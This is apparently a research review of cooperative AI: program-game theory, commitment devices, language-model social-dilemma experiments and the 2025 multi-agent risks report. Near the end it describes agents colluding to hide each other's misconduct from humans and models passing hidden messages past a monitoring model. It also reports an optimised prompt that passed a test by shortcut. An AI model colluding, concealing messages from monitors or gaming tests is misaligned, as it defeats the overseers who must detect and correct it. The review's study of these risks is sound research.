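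CliqueBot is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it defects against a copy of itself that differs only by an added comment. If two companies independently wrote programs with the same policy, the programs would therefore defect against each other.

FairBot looks at behaviour instead. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each waits for proof that the other will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they are not:

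1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. The proof system can establish this from FairBot's code.
3. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. AI safety researchers contributed to this theory early on. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

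A real program cannot search forever, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a version that considers only proofs up to a certain length. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. They also found pairs of designs that unexpectedly cooperate and pairs that unexpectedly defect, and they listed ten open problems. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved one of the field's open problems and wrote the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof.

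Another kind of program simulates the other program instead of proving things about it. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without simulating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes the close connection between these programs and repeated games. Suppose a program cooperates without simulating 5 percent of the time and otherwise copies what the other program does in the simulation. An opponent that always defects gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, instead of the 3 it could get by cooperating.

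### Cooperating with whoever is similar

Companies rarely publish everything about their AI systems. Even if they did, a neural network would need to process another network at least as large as itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies what two agents could achieve if each saw only one number, a noisy measure of how different they are.

In its main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate.

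Suppose Row lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it defects more often. The gap is now 0.1, so Row cooperates 80 percent of the time. But Column also sees a larger difference and cooperates only 90 percent of the time. Row gains 3 when Column cooperates and 1 when Row itself defects, so becoming less like Column reduces Row's average payoff to 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9.

Getting agents to learn this is harder. Randomly initialized networks that took turns adapting to each other generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only when they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random strategies. Someone also has to supply a measure of similarity that a cheating agent cannot fake.

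### Changing the game

Many games have several equilibria, and it can be impossible to say which one the players will reach. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken, in which each hopes the other will give way, or get $5 each instead. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to the game that leaves no player worse off, whichever equilibrium they would have reached without it.

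For example, suppose two companies' agents claim the same resource, and if both insist, a lawsuit costs each company 10. The companies could agree to use arbitration instead, which costs each of them 2. But the agents might insist more often if they knew the cost had fallen. The companies therefore tell their agents to choose as if it were still 10. If the agents then behave exactly as before, each company saves 8 whenever both agents insist and loses nothing otherwise.

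This approach has two weak points. It assumes that agents will treat the two games alike, and it tempts each company to cheat by telling its own agent the true cost, so that the agent insists more often. The companies therefore need a commitment device. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the players' programs work out what they would have done by default and replace a wasteful result with one that is better for both. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) continues work on the idea.

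A more familiar solution is to change the payoffs with a contract. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets reinforcement learners agree to binding payments that depend on what each does. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 3. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector brings 0 + 3 = 3 instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

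Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents can see the whole state of the game and have enough kinds of contract to choose from, rational play always leads to the highest total payoff. In practice, the learning agents had trouble finding good contracts, so the researchers developed a training method to help.

The theory of commitment is graded "sustained". Researchers have found several ways to make cooperation rational, but each requires readable code, a reliable measure of the agents' similarity, or someone to enforce payments.

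### Can language models use readable programs?

Language models can write programs and read those written by others, so researchers can now test program games with agents that weren't built for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could interpret strategies written as code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string.

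They then had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and let them rewrite the programs nine times. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

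After the first round, the programs mostly stopped inspecting each other's code and relied on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies that cooperate when the other program cooperates. These strategies work even when programs can't read each other's code, so the experiment is stronger evidence that models can understand strategic programs than that models need program equilibrium to cooperate.

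### Which mechanisms sustained cooperation?

The broadest comparison of commitment devices so far is by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers choose a price from $2 to $5 and each gains by slightly undercutting the other;
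- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who may keep the returns;
- a public goods game, in which three players can pay into a common fund that grows by half before they share it equally.

The researchers added one mechanism at a time. The scores run from 0 (the payoff when everyone defects) to 1 (the payoff when everyone cooperates). The last column shows the results when they simulated users switching to whichever models earned more.

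| Mechanism | How it works | Average score | Score after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and see the last three rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | Partners change, and players see how new partners acted before | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, long record | Players also see how their partners' earlier partners acted | 0.23 | Not measured |
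| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published plan act for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree to payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four families of mechanism can sustain full cooperation among rational players, so the differences in results come from how the models used them. Reputation was the least effective. Models usually defected against partners who had just defected, as they should in theory, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Results got worse when the models had more information about the past, perhaps because they handled long histories badly.

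For mediation and contracts, the models had to write proposals and vote on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. This makes delegating safe. Delegating was a rational choice under 80 to 89 percent of the mediators the models proposed for this game and the trust game. A group needs only one good proposal, so a few models that wrote weak ones did little harm. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, which is the main reason mediation scored below contracts.

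Contracts also moved money between the players. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" with contracts. The average score can therefore be high even when the bargain is unequal, and a user might reasonably want an agent that negotiates harder.

The near-perfect scores in the last column call for some caution because they describe populations in which the models that handled a mechanism badly had become rare. The larger limitation is that the researchers' software carried out every mediator's plan and collected every payment. *CoopEval* shows that capable models can design and use commitments that somebody else enforces, but not who would enforce them outside the experiment.

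Experiments on commitment are also graded "sustained", and there is some evidence that the agenda mattered. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave money to both *CoopEval* and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's project, and both papers cite a shorter version of the agenda that Dafoe and others published in *Nature* in 2021.

### Norms, authorities and reputations

The agenda divides institutions into decentralised ones, such as norms, and centralised ones, such as elections and auctions, in which an authority sets the rules. A norm can turn into a formal rule. On file-sharing networks, for instance, people may first refuse to share with those who give nothing back, and the network's designers can later build in slower downloads for users who don't share.

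For decentralised institutions, the agenda proposed building agents that can apply a norm to unfamiliar partners and studying how mixed groups of people and machines enforce norms. The Melting Pot and Concordia contests tested parts of agents' ability to apply norms to unfamiliar partners, but much less is known about how mixed groups enforce them.

Dafoe and colleagues suggested that people choose the goals of a centralised institution and leave an AI system to design its rules. Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in 2022 with a game in which players invested unequal sums in a common fund. Their system learned a way of sharing out the proceeds that most players preferred to the alternatives. Dafoe and colleagues had warned that people might not trust even good rules if they could not understand them, since part of the appeal of a simple election is that voters can see how it works.

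Economists and computer scientists were already studying auctions, voting and reputation systems, so the theory of institutions counts as absorbed by other fields. Experimental work has continued, though most experiments involve small groups and simple games.

Reputation systems are also harder to build for software agents. *CoopEval* gave each player an accurate record of its partner. In an open market, though, an agent with a bad record might restart under a new name, or one owner could run a thousand agents that praise one another. A reputation system therefore needs a way to identify agents and their owners.

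### What has been built

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes ways to solve this problem. Identity binding would link an agent to a legally recognised person or company, without necessarily making the name public. Certification would provide assurance about how the agent behaves, and an agent ID would hold this information. The paper also proposes commitment devices, channels reserved for agents, and ways to report incidents and undo harmful actions.

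Engineers have made the most progress on identity and permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes work by South and colleagues that lets a user give an agent limited authority by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which websites already use for login and access. It also describes a sandbox that freezes an agent if its supervisor disconnects. But according to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating to an agent, and no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents.

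Companies have also released protocols that let agents reach tools, other agents and payment systems. They differ in how much they enforce.

| System | What it does | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (Anthropic, 2024) | Connects models to tools and data | No promises, though a tool's owner can refuse access |
| Agent2Agent (Google, 2025) | Lets agents advertise their abilities and pass each other tasks | No promises; it passes messages |
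| Agent Payments Protocol (Google, 2025) | Attaches the user's signed authorisation to a purchase | Nothing by itself, but it gives sellers and banks evidence of what the user allowed |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe, 2025) | Lets an agent pay without seeing the user's card details | Limits on the seller and the amount |
| Smart contracts on a blockchain | Hold money and release it when certain conditions are met | Payment, if a program can check the conditions |

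Most of these systems control what an agent may do on its owner's behalf. That is useful, but it addresses a vertical problem in the agenda's terms. If one company's agent promises another's to deliver a report by Friday, Agent2Agent can transmit the promise but cannot enforce it. A smart contract could hold the payment until Friday, but it could not easily check the report's quality. The companies would need a trusted judge or an ordinary court to do that.

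Proposals for agent markets would supply more of the missing rules. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Joel Leibo, suggested giving each user's agent an equal budget to bid for scarce resources, in a market partly separated from the human economy to contain any damage. When Microsoft researchers built a simulated market the same year, customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which rewarded sellers for speed more than quality. The special corporation proposed in *How to Count AIs* could also discourage agents from breaking contracts, since they would have assets to lose.

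Security and payment engineers have taken up the work on identity and permissions for commercial reasons. Little has been deployed to support binding commitments between agents with different owners, apart from smart contracts, which people were already using in 2020.

### Promises, threats and collusion

Program equilibrium illustrates the agenda's warning that whoever can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Suppose Column submits a program that cooperates two-thirds of the time if Row always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. Row gets (2/3) × 3 = 2 by always cooperating and at most 1 otherwise. Column gets (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 5, or about 3.67, if Row always cooperates. Readable code therefore supports extortion as well as fair agreements. If both players commit to such demands before seeing the other's, they may end up in the destructive conflict that worried Jesse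 Clifton at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Similarity-based cooperation may be safer in this respect. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, the best equilibrium is unique and treats both players equally, under some conditions on how the agents measure similarity. Dafoe and colleagues also suggested that multilateral commitments might favour cooperation over coercion, which is plausible because anyone whose consent is required can refuse a coercive arrangement.

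However, people outside the arrangement cannot refuse. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI agents that developers use to check one another's work. Each agent may gain by reporting the other, but both may prefer that neither reports, so cooperating in this prisoner's dilemma means hiding misconduct from humans. In their experiments, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more of this cooperation. Developers who want agents from different companies to trade may therefore want to make the agents easier for one another to read, while those who use one agent to monitor another have a reason to make them harder to read.

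## Do experiments with language-model agents in social dilemmas answer the questions of 2020?

Researchers can test a language model in a social dilemma by describing the situation in English and seeing what the model does. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced a set of simulations called GovSim for this purpose. They cite both 2020 agendas, and the Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for the work.

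### Five fishermen and a lake

In GovSim's fishery, five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then learn what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons.

If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month. If each takes 12, 40 remain and grow to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock collapses first. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

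Most models ran each scenario five times, with these combined results.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

These models are now more than two years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but Piatti and colleagues' attempt to improve the results is more instructive. They used universalization, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Runs then lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from moral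 reasoning and how much from being told the limit.

Arithmetic was probably a large part of the problem. Models that had to choose a catch without discussion chose a sustainable one at most 30 percent of the time. The models that did better on such questions also kept the resource alive longer. Discussion helped the stronger models, which overused the resource by 22 percent more without it.

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a cooperative group could cope with a selfish member. Four GPT-4o agents shared the resource for three months, and then a fifth joined that had been instructed to care only about its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. In one of the successful runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

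### Generosity across generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied whether cooperation could develop as new agents replaced old ones. They took their definition of cooperation from the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda, which Hughes co-wrote.

Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play a donor game. In every round they meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair may give some of its units to the other, which receives twice as much. No two agents meet again, so an agent gains from giving only if later partners reward it. The donor can see what the recipient last gave, how generous the agent that received that gift had been before, and so on, up to three steps back.

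After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own, and play in the next generation. If every donor gave away everything it had, the average agent would end a generation with 30,720 units.

The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of three models, for ten generations each time. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 percent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two runs that failed. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but small differences at the start seem to have had large effects.

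In a second version, a donor could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did so in 0.06 percent of encounters and ended up richer than they did without the option. Gemini agents did so in 14 percent and ended up much poorer.

Claude's improvement may not have come from selection alone. New Claude agents often made the survivors' strategies more generous when rewriting them, which would raise donations even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) therefore adds a neutral condition to a similar experiment to separate the effects of selection and rewriting.

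### Do models that reason contribute less?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round. The game was like the one in *CoopEval*, except that the shared fund grew by 60 percent instead of 50. If all seven agents contribute everything, each gets back 32 tokens. An agent that contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends up with about 47, because each token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that contributes it.

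Before each round, agents also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. A punishment cost the punisher one token and its target three. The prompt did not give the agents a goal.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Decisions to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
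| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

OpenAI's reasoning models (the bottom five rows) contributed less than the others. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 on average. However, o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned for longer, so the amount of reasoning can't be the whole explanation. At high reasoning effort, its agents earned only 37 tokens a round, probably because of punishment. They would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

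### When a longer memory makes things worse

In theory, remembering the past helps agents cooperate, because they can reward partners who cooperated and punish those who didn't. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open models in four games. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the copies could see, from none to 80. They prompted the agents to aim for long-term rewards and told them there was a 99 percent chance of another round.

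A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or higher. The models differed widely in the public goods game.

| Model | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 4% |
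| Mistral 7B | 75% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44% | 5% |

Another experiment tested whether cooperation had dropped simply because long prompts confuse models. The trust game prompt still contained 80 rounds, but invented records of cooperation replaced all except the last two. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the drop was mostly due to what the records contained. With a long memory, agents keep reacting to a defection that would soon have disappeared from a short one.

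Written reasoning often made this worse. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7 percent of the time when it reasoned first and 100 percent of the time when it answered directly. But the effect depended on the kind of reasoning. After the researchers trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35 to 100 percent. They did not select the examples by final choice, but 98 percent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in general.

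*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) looked for the stage of training at which the problem arises. It tested three versions of each of seven families of small open models: a base version that had only learned to predict text, one that had also learned from example answers, and one that had then been trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of seven games, with either 2 or 40 past rounds visible.

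Across six of the games, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base versions, 8 in those trained to imitate example answers and 11 in the final versions. Most of the difference between the base and final versions therefore came from the imitation training. The researchers suggest, but didn't directly test, that trained models may withdraw more readily after a defection, which gives their partners a reason to withdraw as well.

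The final versions were also about 9 points more cooperative than the example-trained ones in a single public goods decision, but about 1 point less cooperative in repeated play. A developer who tests a model only on single decisions could easily misjudge how it will behave in repeated play with a partner.

### Paying to warn someone else

Most of these games are decades old, but *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) introduces a new one based on moral hazard, an old problem in economics. Moral hazard arises when effort is burdensome and hard for others to observe. Someone who bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit may then do too little.

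In the two-player version, each agent must choose among several options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying for a check and giving up a small job of its own. It can then post a warning. In the main version, the unsafe option also has the highest visible value, so an agent without a warning tends to choose it.

Each agent gets 0.35 for the job, 0.15 for a correct choice, and another 0.50 if both agents succeed. If checking reduces an agent's payoff by k, and agents always pass on and follow warnings, one agent's payoffs are as follows.

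| | Partner checks | Partner does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks | 0.65 − k | −k |
| Agent does the job | 0.50 | 0.35 |

When k is 0.10, as in the main experiment, an agent whose partner checks does best by checking too. An agent that checks alone loses out, so each has to trust the other to check. Between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by leaving the checking to its partner. Above 0.30, both do better if neither checks.

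In the main setting, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every run, Claude Opus 4.8 in 78 percent, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22 percent and Fable 5 in none. Part of this gap comes from formatting errors rather than a lack of cooperation, since about half of the answers from Fable and Muse did not follow the required format.

A separate experiment fixed the partner's behaviour and varied how much of the team's reward went to the agent being tested. Sol always checked when checking slightly raised its own payoff and never when it slightly lowered it. Fable never succeeded in the full game but was the most willing to make sacrifices here, checking in 98 percent of the cases where this lowered its own payoff, compared with 46 percent for Opus. All three models could work out which action gave them the higher payoff.

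### Why the studies disagree

GovSim suggests that more capable models cooperate better, while the public goods experiment suggests that reasoning models cooperate worse. Differences between the games explain much of this, because better reasoning can favor cooperation in one and discourage it in the other. Fish left in the lake double, so even a selfish agent can gain from restraint if it looks far enough ahead and the others hold back too. In one round of the public goods game, contributing always costs the contributor money.

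Instructions probably matter as well. GPT-4o was the best model in GovSim, contributed about two-thirds of its tokens in the public goods game, and became less generous in all five runs of the donor game. GovSim's instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation, and those for the public goods game gave no goal. But agents in the donor game were told to maximise their own units and were warned that only the better half would survive, which makes a rival's gain a threat. The rules of the three games also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

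The behavior of Llama 3.3 70B gives some support to the idea that models have stable habits within a game. The model contributed nearly everything in both public goods experiments, even though their rules and prompts differed. But its collapse in the trust game shows that such a habit doesn't always carry over to another game.

The findings on information can also be partly reconciled. Vallinder and Hughes found that Claude did worse when donors could see only one step back instead of three, whereas *The Memory Curse* found harm mostly from histories longer than about five rounds. Agents may therefore cooperate best with a little history. That doesn't explain why longer reputation records reduced cooperation in *CoopEval*, where even the longer records were short.

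Results can change quickly with new model releases. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or let the pot grow. GPT-5.4 always took the larger share from the third turn onwards, whereas GPT-5.1, released less than six months earlier, kept cooperating. The choice of model affected behaviour more than the version of the game or the type of prompt did. Some small models failed a test of their understanding of the rules, so their choices are weak evidence of how willing they are to cooperate.

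### Do these games test what the agenda wanted?

The 2020 Cooperative AI agenda was about agents whose principals want partly different things and that may have to deal with strangers, including people. The table compares the six studies with that aim. It also shows whether each study's game was likely to be absent from the models' training data. Prior exposure to the game was hardly a concern for agents that learned from scratch.

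| Study | Mixed motives? | Different principals? | Unfamiliar partners? | Game absent from training data? | Humans take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim | Yes | No | Only the greedy newcomer | No, though the setting was new | No |
| Donor game | Yes | No | New partners each round, but all the same model | No | No |
| Public goods game | Yes | No | No, copies of one model | No | No, only a comparison |
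| *The Memory Curse* | Yes | No | No, copies of one model | No | No |
| *COOPSHIFT* | In most games | No | Copies, with invented histories in some tests | No | No |
| Malenfant | Depends on the cost of checking | No | Scripted partners in one experiment | Probably | No |

All six studies give agents separate scores, but nobody outside the game owns the fish or the tokens, so an agent that gives away its points harms no one. If each agent in the donor game were managing somebody's savings, Claude might be failing at its job by being so generous. Someone designing an agent for real use has to decide how far it may sacrifice its principal's interests for the common good, and these experiments provide no evidence on what principals would accept.

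Playing against copies also makes cooperation easier than it might be in a market, because two copies tend to interpret the rules the same way and to be generous or suspicious at the same moments. Vallinder and Hughes list this as a limitation and expect real populations to be mixed. The Concordia contest tested agents with strangers in conversations where interests conflicted, so it was closer to the agenda in this respect.

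In these experiments, people serve only as a standard of comparison. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), for example, compares language models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma with those from a separate study of humans. But a model can cooperate as often as people do and still be a poor partner, for instance by cooperating at the wrong times. Piatti and colleagues wrote in 2024 that adding humans to GovSim was a promising next step. CICERO had already negotiated with people in 2022, though in a game where only some of the players could gain.

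### Recall of the textbook

As in Concordia, a model may be repeating its training data instead of working out how to cooperate, and this is more likely in a textbook game such as the prisoner's dilemma. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) makes this objection to an experiment in which groups of models settled on shared conventions. The models could have recognised a coordination game from its payoffs and reproduced the usual outcome. Their choices alone don't show whether this happened or a convention emerged in the group.

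Some of the results in *The Memory Curse* fit this objection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous of its four games, five of the seven models cooperated almost all the time, regardless of how much history they were given. Cooperation by one of those five, GPT-OSS-120B, nearly vanished in the public goods game. The prisoner's dilemma also had fewer players than the public goods game, so its fame is only one possible reason for the difference.

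Other results are harder to explain by recall alone. *COOPSHIFT* used 84 combinations of payoffs and found that trained models responded to them. As contributing to the common fund became less rewarding, cooperation fell from 43 to 34 percent in the versions trained on examples, but only from 60 to 57 percent in the base versions. A model that only recognised the name of the game would not react to its payoffs, but the trained models might still have learned from books how players usually react.

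Disguised and novel games give a better answer. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, nobody tells the agents the rules, so they can't look up a strategy. Malenfant's game has new rules, and the models still differed greatly in how well they cooperated, so the differences between models are not confined to textbook examples.

Even a new game may not be a valid test. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the models' prompts, which raised Muse's success rate from 22 to 100 percent. But Muse had almost stopped checking on its partner's behalf. Its new prompts included an instruction to treat the option with the highest visible value as unsafe, and in the main version that option always was. When Malenfant made the lowest-valued option unsafe instead, success fell to zero. A second method rewarded only checks that improved the result across different hidden hazards. With those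 prompts, Muse always checked and succeeded in every version.

Researchers could apply the same kind of test to older games by changing the payoffs until the famous answer is wrong, or by describing the game in an unfamiliar way. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checks of this sort. Its experiments vary how the prompt presents the agent's persona, the prisoner's dilemma and the history of play. Textbook games are still popular. *SocialGym* (2026) includes the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a public goods game among its 22 games, partly because a program can determine the outcome without a judge.

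Recall matters even to someone who only wants to know how a finished product will behave, if that product will face situations unlike any textbook example, as agents in a new kind of market probably would.

### Old questions and new ones

The experiments answer part of what the agenda asked. Dafoe and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could maintain norms without a central authority. Some groups of language models can, at least for a while and when they are all copies of the same model, and conversation helps them. Punishment, which often helps people cooperate, made one model's agents richer and another's poorer. The experiments also give good reason to doubt that general progress in AI will make agents more cooperative, because extra reasoning and a longer memory sometimes made them cooperate less.

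Researchers now mostly ask how cooperative a company's finished model already is, instead of how agents learn to cooperate. This reframes the original question, and the new one is useful to anyone who has to choose a model. *COOPSHIFT* comes closest to the old question because it compares stages of training, but nobody trained those models with these games in mind.

These six studies mostly do not address the agenda's questions about bargaining on behalf of different people and earning the trust of humans who have reasons to be suspicious. Cost may be one reason, since a complete run of the donor game, with ten generations of agents, cost about $10 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9 cents with Gemini 1.5 Flash, far less than paying human players for the same number of decisions.

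## How does the 2025 multi-agent risks report differ from the 2020 agenda?

By early 2025, experiments such as GovSim and the donor game had produced some evidence of how groups of language-model agents fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the harms that can arise when many advanced agents interact, and uses both experiments as case studies. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation led the report, which has 44 authors.

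Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson co-wrote both the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda and the 2025 report. Hughes and Leibo led the report's section on conflict with Jesse Clifton, and Larson advised on it. Allan Dafoe isn't an author of the report, but its acknowledgements thank him for discussions.

### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by asking whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

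Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. For example, two drivers who both want to let an ambulance through may block it if one pulls over to the left and the other to the right. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two GPT-3.5 models, one trained to move right, as American rules require, and the other to move left, as Indian rules require. Another model described the road scene to both. The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 for models without the special training. The training made a clash likely, and a manufacturer would teach its cars the local rules, so the failure rate is a poor guide to real traffic. A more realistic danger is that two systems differ in ways nobody notices until they meet.

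Conflict is any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which at least one agent could have done better without making another worse off. The definition covers overfishing and lawsuits as well as war. A minor example is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. A more serious example comes from a study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even when they had peaceful alternatives.

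Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually secret and at someone else's expense. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one model tried to send another a hidden message that a monitoring model wouldn't detect. GPT-4 succeeded 26 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 percent, while the much older GPT-2 never succeeded.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent may be better at making threats or hiding an arrangement from its overseers.

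### Seven risk factors

The classification also lists seven factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example from the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know relevant things that others don't | A trading agent learned to profit by manipulating a financial benchmark, which misled other traders |
| Network effects | A group's behaviour depends on the connections between its members | News stories lose accuracy as AI models repeatedly rewrite them |
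| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour some kinds of behaviour | Cooperation in the donor game developed differently with different models |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another create feedback loops | Trading algorithms contributed to the flash crash of 2010, when American stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or they bind themselves to dangerous ones | The Soviet Union built a system to ensure nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated |
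| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Moderation bots might together shift the politics of a social network's users, though each only tries to increase engagement |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents allow new kinds of attack | Two models together produced insecure code in 43 percent of attempts, though each alone did so in less than 3 percent |

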